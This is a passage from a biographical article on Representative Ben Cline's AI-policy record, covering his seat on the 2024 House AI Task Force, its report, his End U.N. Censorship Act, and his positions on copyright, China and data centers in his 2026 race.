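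Mike Johnson's career is an encouraging precedent for Cline. Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, won the RSC chairmanship in November 2018, just after Republicans had lost the House. Roll Call's *Mike Johnson elected next Republican Study Committee chairman* reported that he expected the next two years to be the group's "finest moment." Johnson spent his term as chairman in the minority and became speaker of the House in 2023. Mike Pence, an earlier chairman, became vice president.

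Chairing the RSC does not guarantee promotion, however. Pfluger ran for whip, the party's second-ranking post in the minority, but lost to Tom Emmer on November 10, according to *Tom Emmer wins No. 2 spot in House GOP minority* (Green, 2026). Ambitious Republicans also seek the RSC post because it is known for leading to higher positions, so some chairmen's later success may owe as much to their ambition as to the job.

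## Appointment to the 2024 House AI Task Force

Cline's only formal post in AI policy was a seat on the House AI Task Force, a temporary group that House leaders set up in early 2024, during his third term.

### How the House formed the group

On February 20, 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries announced a bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, to which each named twelve members. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. Obernolte is the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI, according to The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025). Lieu majored in computer science.

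The leaders wanted a report with principles, recommendations and policy proposals that both parties could support. According to the announcement from the Office of the Speaker (2024), the group's aims were to keep the United States ahead in AI and to consider what "guardrails" the country might need against threats from the technology. Members were to consult the committees of jurisdiction, which are the House committees with authority over bills on a given subject.

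The Task Force could recommend laws, but it could not amend a bill, vote to send one to the House floor or make a committee hold a hearing. For a recommendation to become law, a member of Congress would have to introduce a bill, and a committee of jurisdiction would have to take it up. The Task Force drew its members from those committees, which gave its recommendations a better chance because the people who had agreed to them could argue for them when a bill arrived.

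### Why Johnson chose Cline

The announcement listed Cline among the twelve Republicans but included no reasons for individual choices. Cline thanked Johnson for the appointment but did not say why he was chosen. Any explanation for his appointment is therefore an inference from the selection criteria, the membership list and his earlier career.

Johnson and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat whom Jeffries appointed, described the selection criteria differently. Johnson said the members "have AI expertise and represent the relevant committees of jurisdiction." Beyer described a group that came from those committees "as well as members with particular expertise in AI," in a release carried by Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer Appointed To Bipartisan Task Force On Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Read literally, Johnson's version gives every member both qualifications, while Beyer's allows for members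 who had only one. Beyer's fits Cline better, because Cline's committee seats are well documented but there is very little evidence that he had expertise in AI.

Cline's seats on the Judiciary and Appropriations committees only partly explain his appointment. Judiciary handles copyright and civil liberties questions raised by AI, and Appropriations decides what agencies can spend on researching and buying it. But both committees had other members on the task force. Judiciary also had Laurel Lee and Darrell Issa, who chaired its subcommittee on intellectual property and the internet, and Appropriations also had Michael Cloud and Scott Franklin.

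Cline was the only one of the twelve Republicans who sat on both committees. Johnson may have liked that one appointee could represent both, though this is an inference. About two dozen Republicans sat on Judiciary alone, and the criteria made all of them eligible.

**Standing with the leadership (inferred).** Johnson knew Cline well. Johnson was the senior Republican on Judiciary's Constitution subcommittee when Cline joined it in 2019, and he chaired the Republican Study Committee during Cline's first two years in Congress. A week before the Task Force announcement, the House had picked Cline and Lee as managers for the Mayorkas impeachment. These connections are on record, but no direct evidence shows that they won Cline the seat. They may help explain why a speaker choosing twelve people from more than 200 Republicans would think of him.

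Party balance may also have played a role, though this inference is more speculative. Press reports identify Cloud and another appointee, Eric Burlison, as fellow Freedom Caucus members. Johnson may have wanted hardline conservatives on the task force so that the party's right would find the group's report harder to dismiss. He might equally have chosen all three for other reasons.

Cline's documented technology work before the appointment was limited. He had worked on internet issues as Goodlatte's aide and may have run a small technology marketing company. Most recently, on September 18, 2023, five months before the appointment, he introduced a bill to stop American money from supporting a United Nations fact-checking tool called iVerify. It attracted ten cosponsors, all Republicans, according to ProPublica's *End U.N. Censorship Act*. The bill shows an interest in how governments and technology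 companies treat online speech, but not expertise in AI.

Other members had clearer credentials. Many already belonged to the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, according to DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force*, which listed Obernolte, Lieu, Beyer and Anna Eshoo as examples. The list did not include Cline, but it was only a selection. The Office of Valerie Foushee (2024) identified three Democratic appointees as members of the House Science Committee. Republican Kat Cammack chairs the Republican Study Committee's task force on emerging technologies, according to The American Bazaar, although she may have taken that post after 2024.

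Cline was most likely appointed because his committees made him eligible and Johnson already knew him. His technology record probably mattered less.

### Cline's statement and his part in the work

Cline's statement on his appointment, which Rocktown Now published, stayed close to the leaders' announcement. He praised American leadership in technology and called AI "a key driver of future economic growth." He warned about competitors "with adversarial intentions" and said that Congress had to think through AI's effects on national security, privacy and the economy. His main addition was privacy, which the announcement had not mentioned. He said he wanted policies that would make AI "a force for good," but he didn't propose any.

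Cline's activity after his appointment is mostly undocumented. The Task Force met 25 times, according to The Ripon Society, and public accounts of its work center on Obernolte and Lieu. On June 13, 2024, Steve Scalise, then the House majority leader, met the Task Force's Republican members and the committee chairs to discuss the party's position on AI for the rest of that year and the next Congress. Axios' *Catch me up* (2024) reported the meeting but did not list the attendees. As one of the Republican members, Cline may well have attended.

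He also had a chance to influence the final text. Obernolte planned to send all the members the draft, give them time to review it and then collect their comments at a meeting, as he explained in Punchbowl News' *House AI draft report heading to task force members*. Whether Cline asked for changes is unknown.

### The December 2024 report

Johnson and Jeffries received the report on December 17, 2024. Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* lists 273 pages, with 66 findings and 85 recommendations in 15 subject areas, while Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, give 253 pages and 89 recommendations. The report's central idea is that existing agencies would each regulate AI in their own field and Congress would fill gaps step by step, which DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with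 focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) calls a sectoral approach. The parts on intellectual property and civil rights come closest to the Judiciary Committee's work. On copyright, the report noted that many of the disputes were already before the courts and that the need for legislation was not always clear, but it still recommended clarifying intellectual property law and countering deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, video or audio of real people. On civil rights, it called for humans to look for and correct flaws in AI systems that help make important decisions about people. It treated preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, as an option for Congress and recommended further study of existing AI rules. Its support for continued federal spending on basic AI research is most relevant to the Appropriations Committee.

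None of this can be attributed to Cline personally. Lieu said in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, from Hakeem Jeffries' office, that the members had reached a shared vision despite their "wide spectrum of political views." They ranged from Cline to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat on her party's left. A report that 24 people with such different views could accept shows, at most, what Cline was willing to accept.

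House leaders do not appear to have renewed the Task Force when a new Congress began in January 2025. Two members, Eshoo and Michelle Steel, had left the House by then, and there is no sign that they were replaced. CSIS's *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation* uses the past tense, saying that Obernolte "co-chaired" the group. The main evidence that the Task Force continued is an article about a separate commission that House Democrats had formed. That article, the Office of Ted Lieu's *Jeffries meet new House Dem AI commission*, says that Lieu "co-chairs" the Task Force, but the present tense is probably loose wording.

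The group had no power over bills, and its members' proposals soon stalled. In June 2025, Beyer said in Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025) that members had reintroduced all of their earlier proposals, but no committee had taken any of them up. One was his and Obernolte's CREATE AI Act, which would make permanent a national program that gives researchers access to AI tools. Beyer blamed the delay on the fight over government funding and on Trump's tax and spending bill.

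### The iVerify bill

Pending bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so Cline reintroduced his iVerify proposal on January 15, 2025, as H.R. 417, with Cloud and Andy Ogles of Tennessee as cosponsors. The House sent it to the Foreign Affairs Committee, on which Cline doesn't sit.

The United Nations Development Programme created iVerify to check the accuracy of online claims. Cline objects that such tools can label legitimate speech as false and that American taxpayers help pay for them, since the United States is the UN's largest contributor. Defenders of fact-checking would answer that a label adds information and leaves the original statement in place. That reply is partly fair, but a label can still do damage if platforms use it to decide which posts to hide.

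The bill goes well beyond iVerify. As the text of U.S. Congress' *End U.N. Censorship Act* (2025) shows, it would do four things:

- bar every federal department from funding iVerify
- bar federal funding for "any other effort that seeks to label speech" as misinformation, disinformation or malinformation
- end voluntary contributions to any UN body that supports iVerify, a similar platform or other labeling work
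- stop contributions to other international organizations for the same purposes.

The second ban extends beyond the UN and foreign programs. Read literally, it could stop an American agency from labeling a foreign government's propaganda as disinformation, even though Cline has often warned about foreign adversaries. It has no exception for emergencies or elections.

The bill also has a drafting problem. It would permanently cancel any money withheld, starting on the date when "the Secretary makes the determination described in subsection (a)(1)." But subsection (a)(1) only bans funding for iVerify and describes no determination. A committee could easily fix this, but none had taken up the bill by June 2026, when CongressDocket's page on the *End U.N. Censorship Act* still listed the day of introduction as the date of the last action. Unless the bill passes first, it will expire when the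 current Congress ends in January 2027.

Cline presents the bill as part of his work on AI, but its text does not mention artificial intelligence and would apply equally to human fact-checkers.

### China, regulation and copyright

Cline explained his views on AI most fully in an interview for the podcast "Regulating AI." The interview probably dates from 2025, since Lieu's episode of the same series had come out by early April of that year (Office of Ted Lieu, *California lawmaker Ted Lieu discusses AI regulation and legislative efforts*, 2025).

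According to Mukherjee's account of the interview, Cline's main concern was that China could dominate AI and set the rules for its use. He thought the Biden administration had not been aggressive enough in response. He mainly proposed increasing supply, with more computer chips made in the United States, more varied sources of energy, and faster permits for infrastructure. He wanted Congress to protect free speech, privacy and due process without holding back private companies, and cited iVerify as an example of a threat to speech. He also said AI should not replace human judgment in the courts, a natural concern for a former prosecutor and one consistent with the Task Force's advice on important decisions.

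He took a similar position at a House Judiciary Committee hearing, apparently in the spring of 2025. In a video published by Forbes, he began by mocking "pro-regulatory" Democrats, then asked Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors less regulation, what "heavy-handed regulations" would do to the American industry. She replied that if rules distracted American companies, much of the world would end up using Chinese products.

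Cline then turned to copyright. Technology companies argue that copying protected works to train AI is fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Cline told Melugin that the practice could badly hurt artists and journalists, and asked whether the country should keep AI developers from profiting from "stolen intellectual property." He also asked whether the courts would make developers pay for licenses, citing The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI. Melugin called the concerns valid but did not think Congress needed to act yet, and warned that limiting access to data could hurt newer companies.

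Cline may have been testing the witness rather than stating a position, but "stolen" is the copyright owners' term, and developers reject it. The exchange suggests that he is more open to limits on AI companies when they protect someone's property than to regulation in general. Paying for licenses would raise developers' costs, much as regulation would, and he did not say how he would weigh that against competition with China.

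His views on AI are harder to infer from his votes. In May 2025 he voted for the House version of Trump's tax and spending bill, which would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. This ban went much further than the Task Force's report, which had recommended study. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban before the bill became law. Because the bill was mainly about taxes and spending, a Republican could have supported it while disliking the AI provision.

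### Data centers in the 2026 campaign

By the time of Cline's race against Beth Macy, the AI issue that most directly affected his voters was the spread of data centers, which house the computers that run AI systems. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and they use a lot of electricity and water.

Macy attacked Cline's record on data centers, and Yancey (2026) fact-checked her charges on September 21 in *Perriello, Macy hit McGuire, Cline on data centers*. Ten days later, the two candidates seemed to agree on the need for a moratorium on data centers, according to Elizabeth Beyer (2026) in *Cline and Macy appear aligned on one issue in the 6th District*, though they accused each other of profiting from technology and energy companies through investments or campaign contributions. It is unclear how long a pause Cline wanted, or whether he thought Congress, the state or local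 governments should impose it.

Cline could also point to his vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House passed 417 to 3 on September 16. The bill would have required states to consider a standard under which a data center covers the full cost of the grid upgrades a power company makes to serve it, according to Duyshart in *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act*. States could still have rejected the standard. Cline promoted his vote in a newsletter on September 23, and the Senate defeated the bill a week later.

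In *Ben Cline on data centers*, an opinion piece for the Augusta Free Press, Bull (2026) asked whether Cline had known that the bill would fail and had misled his constituents. The piece offers no evidence for this, and it is not unusual for a congressman to advertise a vote he cast the week before. Bull's stronger point is that Cline voted with the majority for data center tax breaks in the state legislature in 2008, 2010 and 2016.

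Cline's support for a moratorium may have been sincere despite those votes. The industry was far smaller in 2008, and a legislator can reasonably subsidize a new industry and then want to slow it down once it strains the grid. Cline had already acknowledged that strain in the podcast interview, but his solution then was to build energy infrastructure faster. He first supported a pause on data centers during his closest race for Congress, against an opponent who was already campaigning on the issue.
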